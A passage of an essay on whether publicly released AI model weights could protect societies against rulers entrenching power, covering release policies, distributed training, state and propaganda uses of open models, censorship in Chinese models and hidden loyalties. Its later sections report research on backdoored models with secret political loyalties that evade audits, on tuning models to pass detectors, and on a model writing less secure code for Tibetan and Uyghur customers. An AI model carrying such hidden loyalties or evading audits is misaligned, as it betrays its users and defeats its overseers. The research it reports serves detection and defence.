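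The framework from Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. Developers publish a green model in full, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. They choose the zone based on what a skilled attacker could get from the model after removing its safeguards and how much additional danger it brings. A model well below the closed frontier needs only light checks, while one that exceeds it needs the most intensive testing and outside audits. The framework therefore makes it easiest to publish models that trail the closed frontier, as nearly all open models do.

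Z.ai, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through a service, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Ding and Anderson add that the company warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. A staged release that ends with the weights only delays the model's addition to the reserve. But a company can stop at the service stage, which adds nothing to the reserve, without announcing a change of policy.

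Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because later fine-tuning can't easily add a skill the model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Models trained this way could still be widely copied, but they would lack some abilities. An opposition could do without virology, but it would have more need of hacking skills, because finding a flaw in its own software to repair it takes much of the same knowledge as finding one to attack.

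| Proposal | What an opposition could still hold |
|---|---|
| Fixed delay of one to two years | Full copies, always that far behind |
| Approved downloads | Full copies, in the hands of institutions on a list |
| Sandbox access | No copies |
| Staged release ending in publication | Full copies, after a wait |
| Filtered training data | Full copies that lack certain skills |
| Suspended release | Only older models |

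### Training over scattered computers

If every large developer stopped releasing open models, people with copies of existing ones would have to train successors themselves. Alexander notes that people with an open model can use it but can't improve it the way a frontier laboratory can, which is one reason he finds open weights less frightening than he once did. Some projects are trying to change this by training models on computers in different places over the ordinary internet.

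Normal training needs very fast connections, because the chips combine their results after every small adjustment to the weights. When training is scattered across sites, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The sites then exchange their changes, average them and continue. For a model with 72 billion weights at 16 bits, a full exchange is 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours on a 100-megabit line. A project can cut the exchange a hundredfold, to about two minutes, by sending only the largest changes and storing them in very few bits.

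The American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using machines on three continents in 2024. In May 2025 it released INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion weights. It built this model from QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and used scattered machines only for further training on mathematics and programming. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and the score on the GPQA Diamond science questions rose from 66.3% to 66.8%, so nearly all of the model's ability came from Alibaba's model. For a larger model later that year, Prime Intellect used a single cluster of 512 chips.

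Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is a better test because its contributors trained it from scratch. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join without permission, but each participant needed a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which is far more powerful than a home computer. Its developers called it the largest training run of its kind. It scored about 67% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the largest Llama 2 model from July 2023 but well below the 89% scored by the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3.

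| Model | Date | How it was trained | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | Scattered sites | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | Scattered sites | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | One company's cluster | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | One company's cluster | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | One company's cluster | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

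Covenant-72B used about a seventh as much computing as DeepSeek V3 and about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest scattered training runs were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. That seems unlikely, because growth is easy from a tiny base, but each further step needs many more owners of expensive servers to take part.

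The method would also work best for people who need it least. Universities and companies in several free countries could pool their machines openly if the big developers stopped publishing their models, but a banned movement would have to keep its servers running and connected for months without the police finding them.

The opposition's 80 H200 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could perform about 10²⁴ operations in a year. At that rate, it would take six months to repeat the training of Covenant-72B, a little over three years to repeat DeepSeek V3's, and 500 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. The chips could do nothing else during training, so the movement would have to stop running its ten copies of a stronger model in order to build a weaker one. It would do better to fine-tune the best open model it had saved, as Prime Intellect did with a model from Alibaba.

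## How the same models strengthen an entrencher

The fifth premise is that published models help an entrencher's opponents more than the entrencher. Secret police can download the same files as newspaper editors, and they usually have more chips, more staff and far more information about the people they want to find. Researchers and journalists have documented many government uses of open models, mainly in China and Russia, though much of this evidence concerns prototypes and plans. How much a published model adds to a ruler's power depends on the resources the ruler already has.

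### Open models in China's military

The best-known case is ChatBIT, which Chinese military researchers built from Meta's Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that its six developers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. The developers fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues so it could help gather intelligence and inform operational decisions.

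ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, according to *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's text overlaps with a reference text, and, unlike Vicuna, it described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly. News reports that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4 seem to come from an old claim about Vicuna, so they are weak evidence about ChatBIT itself. The developers did not say whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogues a drop in the ocean and questioned whether they had added any real capability.

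Pomfret and Pang say the researchers started from Llama 2. But Cheung describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on a trillion tokens, which fits the first Llama. If the army's researchers used the first Llama, they may have worked from a leaked copy.

Meta said that any use by China's military was unauthorised because its terms prohibited military use, but it had no practical way to enforce that ban against a foreign government. Within days, the company announced that American national security agencies could use Llama. Fortune (2024) pointed out that this conflicted with the same terms.

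Other Chinese studies from 2024 used Llama in simulations. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft manufacturer, had Llama 2 choose the general settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made split-second adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the simulated score by 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms manufacturer Norinco explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises.

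By 2025 interest had moved to DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of military procurement documents for tools built on DeepSeek's models, all from a six-month period. The army's procurement site posts roughly 25,000 notices each day, so these are a tiny share of the total. Reuters, in *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, reported seeing a dozen such tenders itself, and only one that named Qwen. A tender shows what an army wants to buy, and Reuters could not establish whether contractors had built all the products.

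Norinco unveiled the P60 in February 2025, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Other claims deserve more suspicion. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, so either the scenarios were trivial or the comparison is wrong.

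The army's experts disagree about DeepSeek's value. Some said in a Chinese weapons journal that R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that V3 sometimes produced risky results, such as assigning targets too aggressively. According to Cheung and Lau, they also described V3 as the more compact model, although the two have the same number of weights.

Military intelligence may have gone further. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the models the army has adapted for intelligence work very likely include some from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Much of its evidence comes from patent applications, which describe designs rather than working systems. Procurement requests examined by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also show interest in surveillance and deepfakes.

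### Police work, surveillance and propaganda

Domestic uses matter more for entrenchment than jamming radar does, because they concern a government's hold over its own people. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police are testing DeepSeek for analysing video of faces, vehicles and crowds, and for combining case files. Most of these projects are pilots, and officers mainly use the model to draft documents. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* describes a complaints hotline in Liaoning province that uses the model to route calls to the right department, and a police station in Nanchang that also advertised its use. The Foundation suspects that some local governments mainly want attention. Another of its studies of local adoption found that many also lack the computing power to do much more.

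In early 2025 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that the account users were promoting a tool for finding social media posts about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights protests abroad. According to the sales material, the tool's findings went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One user asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The model most often named in the code for the analysis was a Llama model with 8 billion weights. OpenAI could not verify the sales claims or tell whether anyone had deployed the tool.

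The evidence of actual use is stronger in Russia. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes more than 300 websites created that year to CopyCop, a propaganda network that Russian military intelligence supports. Many of the sites pose as local newspapers or political parties. The network probably generates articles with two versions of Llama 3, also with 8 billion weights, with the safeguards removed. It runs them on its own machines, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for. On one site, an invented exclusive about the war in Ukraine ended with a note from the model saying it had tried to keep the tone objective.

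A Chinese company called GoLaxy may be doing something similar. *The GoLaxy Documents*, from the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, published documents that describe a system for collecting data on people, profiling them and spreading propaganda. SC Media reports that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek, among other systems, to create fake profiles. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it (Defense One, 2025).

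| Use | Open model | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop's fake news sites, Russia | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Probably in use |
| Liaoning complaints hotline | DeepSeek | In use, according to a provincial newspaper |
| GoLaxy's propaganda system | DeepSeek | In use, according to leaked documents |
| Chinese police video and case analysis | DeepSeek | Mostly pilots |
| Norinco P60 vehicle | DeepSeek | Unveiled, use by troops unconfirmed |
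| Chinese army tenders | DeepSeek, once Qwen | Requests and contracts |
| Tool for monitoring protests abroad | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Code seen, deployment unconfirmed |
| ChatBIT | Llama, 13 billion weights | Prototype |
| Radar jamming | Llama 2 | Simulation |

The best-established uses of these models involve sorting or writing large amounts of text, and a model that fits on a gaming computer can do much of this work. Old models remain useful for it, to an entrencher as much as to his opponents. His opponents can use a model to translate a leaked memo, and he can use the same model to read intercepted letters.

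The table probably omits many cases. China publishes military tenders and police research journals, and some of its operators exposed their work by asking ChatGPT for help. A government that downloads a model and doesn't disclose its use leaves no such evidence.

### When ChatGPT refused

A closed developer can see a government's request and refuse it, which the publisher of an open model can't do. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user kept returning to have it polish progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Those reports suggested that the police had gone ahead with the campaign without ChatGPT.

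They also described a wider effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. CyberScoop reports that the models included DeepSeek and says the group probably used another model to prepare the campaign that ChatGPT had refused to plan. So the refusal did little to hinder the police. OpenAI learned about the operation only because someone working on it found a closed model convenient for editing. If the operators had used only models on their own machines, no AI company would have had any activity to report.

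### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal of the US Defense Department is the clearest example of a developer resisting its own government. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

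In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until a Friday to agree. TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’* reports that he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

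Better models might resolve his first objection, that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. They would strengthen his second, that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records about Americans, and a model could assemble them into a profile of each person on a scale never possible before.

Hegseth's department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March. Defence contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Claude in military work. Because the government had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes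 to one (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well, but ruled that the department could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. On this reasoning, the ability to refuse makes a supplier risky. A defence department that takes the ruling seriously has good reason to prefer weights on its own machines, where its staff can remove refusals by fine-tuning and no supplier can change the model later.

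The refusal kept Claude out of the work Anthropic objected to, but other AI could still do it, and Amodei even offered to help the department move to another provider. Suppose five companies could each do the job, and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refused would be about 3% (0.5⁵). With only two companies, it would be 25%. Refusals therefore constrain a government most when very few companies have a good enough model. If even one model of that quality is open, the chance that refusals leave the government without one falls to zero.

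Even when another supplier takes the contract, a refusal can also do some good. Because of the dispute, Congress, journalists and voters learned that the department had rejected a limit on mass surveillance, and the government had to defend its conduct in two court cases. If the department had downloaded a model instead, there would have been no deadline, public letter or lawsuit. Its employees could still have leaked the plan, but no outside company would have been in a position to object.

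Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't help when the supplier can't safely refuse a request. Even if DeepSeek kept its weights closed, the Chinese army could still get them. Closed weights also don't help if the entrencher runs the AI company, as in one of Forethought's coup scenarios, because he would decide which requests to refuse.

### Amodei on secret models and computing power

Amodei set out his view of open weights on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry's open letter defending them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the letter followed the surprise caused by Kimi K3, and that critics including David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a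 public good".

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people very deeply. He thinks it does not matter whether such a government publishes its weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its Ministry of State Security. His lesser fear is that attackers will misuse models or that models will escape their developers' control. He thinks open weights may be riskier in these cases, but that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals.

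He instead proposes that governments keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, deter large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. All three measures would also affect the reserve. Chinese developers with fewer chips and less distillation would probably publish weaker models, and testing could delay or block a release.

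The point about secret models partly supports open release, because it means that closing weights would not remove the worst danger. It has little bearing on weaker governments. A dictator in a small country can't train a secret frontier model, so he can only use models that others publish or are willing to sell him. Amodei's company also competes with the Chinese developers he wants to slow down.

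On 15 August Amodei replied more directly to people who see wide distribution as the best check on AI. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he rejected the idea that the choice is between regulation that entrenches a few companies and distribution that spreads power. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because models improve as developers spend more on them. He thought open weights were a little better, but that they mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He would rather rely on institutions such as courts, and on rules that restrain the leading companies and leave room for open models. He supports a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

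Anthropic's own experience over the year is mixed evidence for that, since it won in one court and lost in another. People who want a reserve mainly worry about a ruler who has already packed or ignored the courts. But institutions and copies of the weights can work together. A functioning court can protect a university that keeps them, and a legislature with its own AI can check what a president's officials tell it. Amodei's claim about chips is harder to answer.

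### Model quality and computing power

Suppose that what each side can do with AI is roughly its model quality multiplied by its computing power:

capacity = model quality × computing power

These numbers are invented. The best closed model has a quality of 10 and the best open model has 7. Without open releases, a ruler who lacks a strong developer has a model of quality 2, and his opponents have one of quality 1. A scattered opposition has 1 unit of computing power, a poor ruler has 10, and a ruler with ample chips has 1,000.

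| Ruler | Capacity before release (ruler, opponents) | Capacity after release | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the frontier | 10,000 and 1 | 10,000 and 7 | Falls from 10,000 to 1,429 | Falls from 9,999 to 9,993 |
| Ample chips, no strong model | 2,000 and 1 | 7,000 and 7 | Falls from 2,000 to 1,000 | Rises from 1,999 to 6,993 |
| Little of either | 20 and 1 | 70 and 7 | Falls from 20 to 10 | Rises from 19 to 63 |

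For a ruler with ample chips but no strong model, release halves the ratio and more than triples the difference, because both sides end up with the same model. The ruler loses the advantage of a better model, so the ratio falls to the ratio of their computing power. But he can run the new model on 1,000 units of computing, while his opponents can run it on only one. His model's quality rises by 5, for a gain of 5,000, and theirs rises by 6, for a gain of 6.

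The ratio between the two sides matters more when they compete directly, for instance to find the same software flaw first, but the ruler's total matters more when he wants AI to do work that used to take people. Halving the ruler's advantage does little to help the opposition if the government can now monitor everyone.

Multiplication is also too simple, because a thousand copies of a weak model may fail at a task that one copy of a strong model can do. Going from 2 to 7 could therefore give a ruler or his opponents abilities they did not have at all.

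**A ruler who controls the frontier** gains almost nothing from open release because he already has a better model. His opponents gain, but too little to matter if they are a few activists with home computers. They gain much more if they still have serious hardware. Suppose the head of an AI company tries to seize power with 1,000 units of hardware, while the government and rival companies together have another 1,000 units and only weak models of quality 2. Multiplying units by model quality gives him 10,000 against their 2,000. If they can run an open model on those machines, their total rises to 7,000, so the ratio falls from 5 to 1.4 and the difference from 8,000 to 3,000. The fifth premise is strongest in this case, since the ruler gains almost nothing and his opponents can make full use of the release. This requires chips to be widely distributed before the attempt begins, which fits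 Amodei's point.

**A ruler with ample chips and no strong model** might be an oil-rich monarch who has bought data centres but has no leading AI developer. Without open models, he would usually rent a closed one from a foreign company, which may refuse some of his requests. If a strong model is released openly, he no longer needs that company.

His opponents may even lose ground in relative terms. Suppose that before the release they could reach a closed frontier model abroad through a disguised connection, while its developer refused to serve the government. With quality 10 on one unit, they would have a capacity of 10 and the ruler 2,000, or 200 times as much. The release raises his capacity to 7,000 and leaves theirs at 10, so the ratio rises to 700. If he later cuts the connection, they can fall back on the open model and have a capacity of 7, instead of the 1 they would have without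 it. The reserve therefore helps people who can still use foreign closed models only if they lose that access, while the ruler benefits well before then.

**A ruler with little of either** can still be dangerous, because reading text takes little hardware. Suppose a country has 10 million people, and each writes or says about 3,000 tokens a day in messages and calls, for a total of 30 billion. If a server with eight H200 chips can process 20,000 tokens a second, it can process about 1.7 billion a day, so 18 servers could cover the whole country. At early 2025 prices, their chips would cost about $4.6 million, which almost any government could afford.

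Even with the model, the police would have to intercept the messages, many of which are encrypted, and turn the calls into text. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 10,000 false leads, but a patient government could focus on people who were flagged repeatedly. Without open weights, the government would have to send its citizens' private messages to a foreign company that could refuse the work and expose the surveillance.

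A poor ruler's opponents have one advantage, because his resources are small enough for outsiders to match. Exiles with 20 units of computing power would have twice as much as he does. But exiles in a free country can usually pay for closed models, so open release helps them less than it helps people still at home.

### Whether states would get the models anyway

Supporters of open release reply that governments would have capable AI whatever Meta or Alibaba published. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". China's record supports him, since its military researchers worked with Llama while Chinese models were weaker, then moved to DeepSeek within about a year. If Meta had never published Llama, they would have missed some early practice and perhaps lost some time.

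CSET suggests in an earlier blog post that governments may also find other people's open models too unreliable for their most sensitive work, and instead work with a developer on a closed model so that they can control more of its training. A ruler with a cooperative developer could then have a better model than his opponents, as Amodei fears. CSET also notes in the post that open models can partly undercut export controls on chips, because a government short of chips can fine-tune a finished model instead of training its own.

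The reply is weaker for Russia, which has its own AI developers but whose propaganda network apparently chose Llama anyway. It is weakest for governments with no serious developers. They could perhaps obtain a strong closed model from a Chinese or American company, but the supplier would set the price and might be able to end the service. That would give a foreign government some influence over how the ruler used the model. Foreign governments may well use this influence for their own ends rather than to protect dissidents, but publishing a model's weights removes it permanently.

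### Whether citizens gain more from a first model

Supporters can also argue that an organization's first capable model is worth more to it than an additional one. A ministry already has thousands of analysts, translators and programmers, and often some AI. A newspaper with three reporters may have none of these. The same model could completely change the newspaper's work but make the ministry only slightly faster.

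These gains can be compared by counting doublings, if each doubling is worth the same amount however much capacity a side already has. The opposition's rise from 1 to 7 is about 2.8 doublings. The rise from 2,000 to 7,000 for the ruler with ample chips is about 1.8, and the ruler who controls the frontier gains nothing. By this measure, the opponents gain more in every row of the table. But counting doublings means assuming that only the ratio matters. That assumption fails if a certain level of capacity lets the ruler do something new, such as read everyone's messages, because reaching that level may be worth more than all the doublings before it.

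The ministry can also make a model more useful by combining it with tax records, camera footage and phone data, and can then send officers to arrest whoever the model identifies. The newspaper has its sources and readers, and a model can help it analyze what the sources provide but can't supply files the model was never given.

A ministry's first model can replace employees as well as help them. Chinese policing still relies heavily on manpower, and Cheung and Lau report that officials hope DeepSeek will reduce that need. For a ruler who wants to stay in power permanently, this would save wages and also remove people who might disobey. A clerk who reads intercepted mail may decide to warn the person who wrote it, and any of a ministry's 500 readers might copy a document and give it to a newspaper. If a model takes over their work, the newspaper's editor may still translate documents just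 as well with her own copy of the model, but she will receive fewer leaked memos.

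## Whether the copies can be trusted

The sixth premise is that the copies do what their holders want. An entrencher who cannot seize a reserve might try to shape it, either by influencing how a developer trains a model or by spreading altered copies of a good one. A model might be openly biased, refusing some questions and answering others with propaganda. It might also have a hidden loyalty, or a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Holders can check fairly easily whether someone altered the files after the developer published them, but nobody has a reliable test for hidden loyalties.

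### Censorship in DeepSeek and Qwen

Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

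The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Switching the questions to English also made less difference than switching to a model from another country. Both results suggest the developers restricted political answers on purpose, although Pan and Xu caution that their study can't show that regulation was the cause.

A fabricated answer may not alert the user that something is missing, as a refusal does. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

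Running DeepSeek's R1 privately does not remove this censorship, because it is in the model's weights and therefore in every copy. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three American models did not treat as harmful. For 97% of these prompts, R1 gave a stock pro-government answer instead of refusing. The prompts were chosen because R1 censored them, so they show how it censors but not how often.

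How much a model censors also depends on the language. Tests by NIST's CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by the Central European think tank CEIAS, found this bias in about a third of Kimi's answers and a quarter of DeepSeek's on sensitive topics concerning countries other than China.

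The harm depends on who is trying to entrench their power. An American newspaper investigating its own president could use DeepSeek without caring about its answers about Taiwan. A Uyghur newspaper using it to summarise reports from Xinjiang would have a serious problem, especially if nobody on the staff could check the summaries against the originals.

### How well retraining removes the bias

People who hold copies of an openly biased model can retrain it, as Perplexity did with R1 within weeks of its release. According to *R1 1776*, Perplexity's page for the retrained model, the company removed R1's censorship while preserving its reasoning ability. Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and other AI models as judges.

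In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, without using a fixed list of questions. Their software got the model to name sensitive topics, tested whether it would discuss each one, and used the refused topics to find more. At full precision, the model had lost its political refusals, but a version quantised to 8 bits still refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version would discuss. Perplexity had fixed its own online service by 8 April 2025.

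Quantisation can change what a model will discuss, which is a problem for a reserve because people with little hardware depend on quantised files. Quantisation to 8 bits usually lowers scores on mathematics and science tests so little that holders would have no reason to expect such a change. They would have to test the exact file they planned to use.

Retraining can reduce a model's censorship even if the holder doesn't know which topics are censored. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on general examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics. The share of known facts revealed across ten answers to each question rose from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning examples contained none of those facts, so the model must already have learned them.

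For models too large to retrain, researchers put 16 ordinary questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one. This greatly improved answers from a later version of R1 and from the largest Qwen3.5 model. Without these examples, both models scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty, although the test questions were chosen because another Qwen model had answered them badly. None of the methods tested removed every falsehood.

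The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese government's viewpoint. Removing refusals is probably easier. A model that answers every question about Xinjiang can still use the facts and wording a government spokesman would, and a test that counts refusals would miss this.

### Insecure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs

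Political training may also affect work unrelated to politics. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers gave R1 and other models 50 programming tasks. They added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet", in 121 combinations. Each model received every task five times with every combination, or 30,250 prompts per model. The researchers ran R1's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

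When prompts had no added details, 19% of R1's programs had security vulnerabilities. Lawfare puts the figure for one Western open model at 16%. R1's figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this rise of 8.2 percentage points an increase of almost 50%. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full solution in its reasoning.

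In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. R1 repeatedly built one with severe flaws, including an administration page that anyone could open. The flaws were milder when the request was for a football fan club's website.

Chance could explain part of the main result. There were only 250 programs for each combination. If the baseline was also based on 250 programs, a gap of 8.2 points would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a few of the 121 combinations would show one. But the researchers found significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance wouldn't explain why these are all topics the Chinese government dislikes.

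The measurement could also be wrong, because an AI model scored the programs. It agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 checked cases. Random mistakes would not create a gap between Tibetan and other customers, but political words in the code might have biased the model's scores.

If the effect is real, DeepSeek could have trained R1 to sabotage these customers, but CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely. It favors another explanation, emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. Training R1 to respond negatively to Falun Gong or the Uyghurs might have made it do worse work whenever they came up. CrowdStrike, which sells security services, says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

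Flaws in the code would expose a Uyghur group to hackers whether or not anyone intended them. The group could reduce the risk by leaving its name and cause out of programming requests, since the added details were irrelevant to the tasks. It could also have a model from a different developer review the code.

### How a hidden loyalty would work

The risk is greater if someone deliberately trains a model to serve an entrencher. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and treats it as one of the main ways AI could make a coup possible. Models that had seemed normal could suddenly help the plotters and obstruct everyone else. Forethought is mainly concerned with models inside governments and armies, but the same training could compromise a model that opponents had saved for an emergency.

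*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how these loyalties vary in when they take effect and what they make the model do. A loyalty may take effect only after a password, or whenever the model judges that it could help its principal, the person or organisation it serves. It may make the model take one fixed action or do whatever seems most useful. The narrowest case is a backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response.

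Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists a foreign power, an employee and a misaligned AI system among those who could poison a model, besides its developer. An outsider could do so through the training data, because developers collect so much text from the web that nobody reads most of it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow loyalty of this kind, using three sizes of Qwen2.5. The models encouraged users who already held extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit a particular politician. They did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to set off the behaviour, but in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. In ordinary conversations they were almost indistinguishable from the original models.

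Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five questioning techniques and found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best success rate was 17%. An automated auditing program also failed to tell the loyal models from normal ones in realistic conditions. The models were hard to detect partly because they didn't consistently act on their loyalty, which didn't always appear in the automated tests even when the auditor knew all about it.

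Nobody has shown that current methods can produce a model that understands a politician's interests broadly and looks for its own ways to advance them. A politician trying to entrench himself would most want this kind of loyalty, because he can't predict what his opponents will ask the model in ten years. A hidden behavior triggered by a password would be of little use to him unless he could get his opponents to type the password.

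### What current detection methods find

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. They used an AI model to rate a sample of 100 conversations from each dataset for suspicious content. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. But holders of open weights rarely have the training data, and Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure of it has been falling. More sophisticated attacks can also use training examples that look harmless.

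With the weights, investigators can look inside the model instead. The researchers who have tried this report good results on small models and simple triggers:

| Method | What it needs | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors, no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Models of up to 14 billion weights, mostly fixed triggers |
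| Reading the trigger from the weights | The weights of a fine-tuned model | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Very small models, and attackers can defeat it |
| Comparing internal activity | The weights and a clean comparison model | Ranked prompts near the hidden behaviour well above chance | The test prompts must include something close to the trigger |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Suppose the newspaper editor thinks there is a 5% chance that her model has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 such backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result should lower her estimate to about 0.6%. That result should hardly change her estimate of the chance that the model has a broad loyalty with no fixed trigger. R1 also has nearly 50 times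 as many weights as the largest model tested.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method no longer ranked the trigger first in models trained to defeat it, though traces of the trigger remained in the weights. An attacker can download a published detector and adjust a model until it passes.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares models by training a clean one to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. In one test, the suspect's hidden behavior was quoting the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. The method sorted 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed, and scored 0.78 out of 1 for placing the relevant groups near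 the top, against 0.18 for random order. It also found Qwen2.5's political censorship.

The researchers ran the method without specifying what to look for, but they made sure the 518 groups included a few topics close to the triggers. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger might not think to include anything near it. The method also produces only a list of odd prompts, which someone then has to interpret.

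### Checking that a file has not changed

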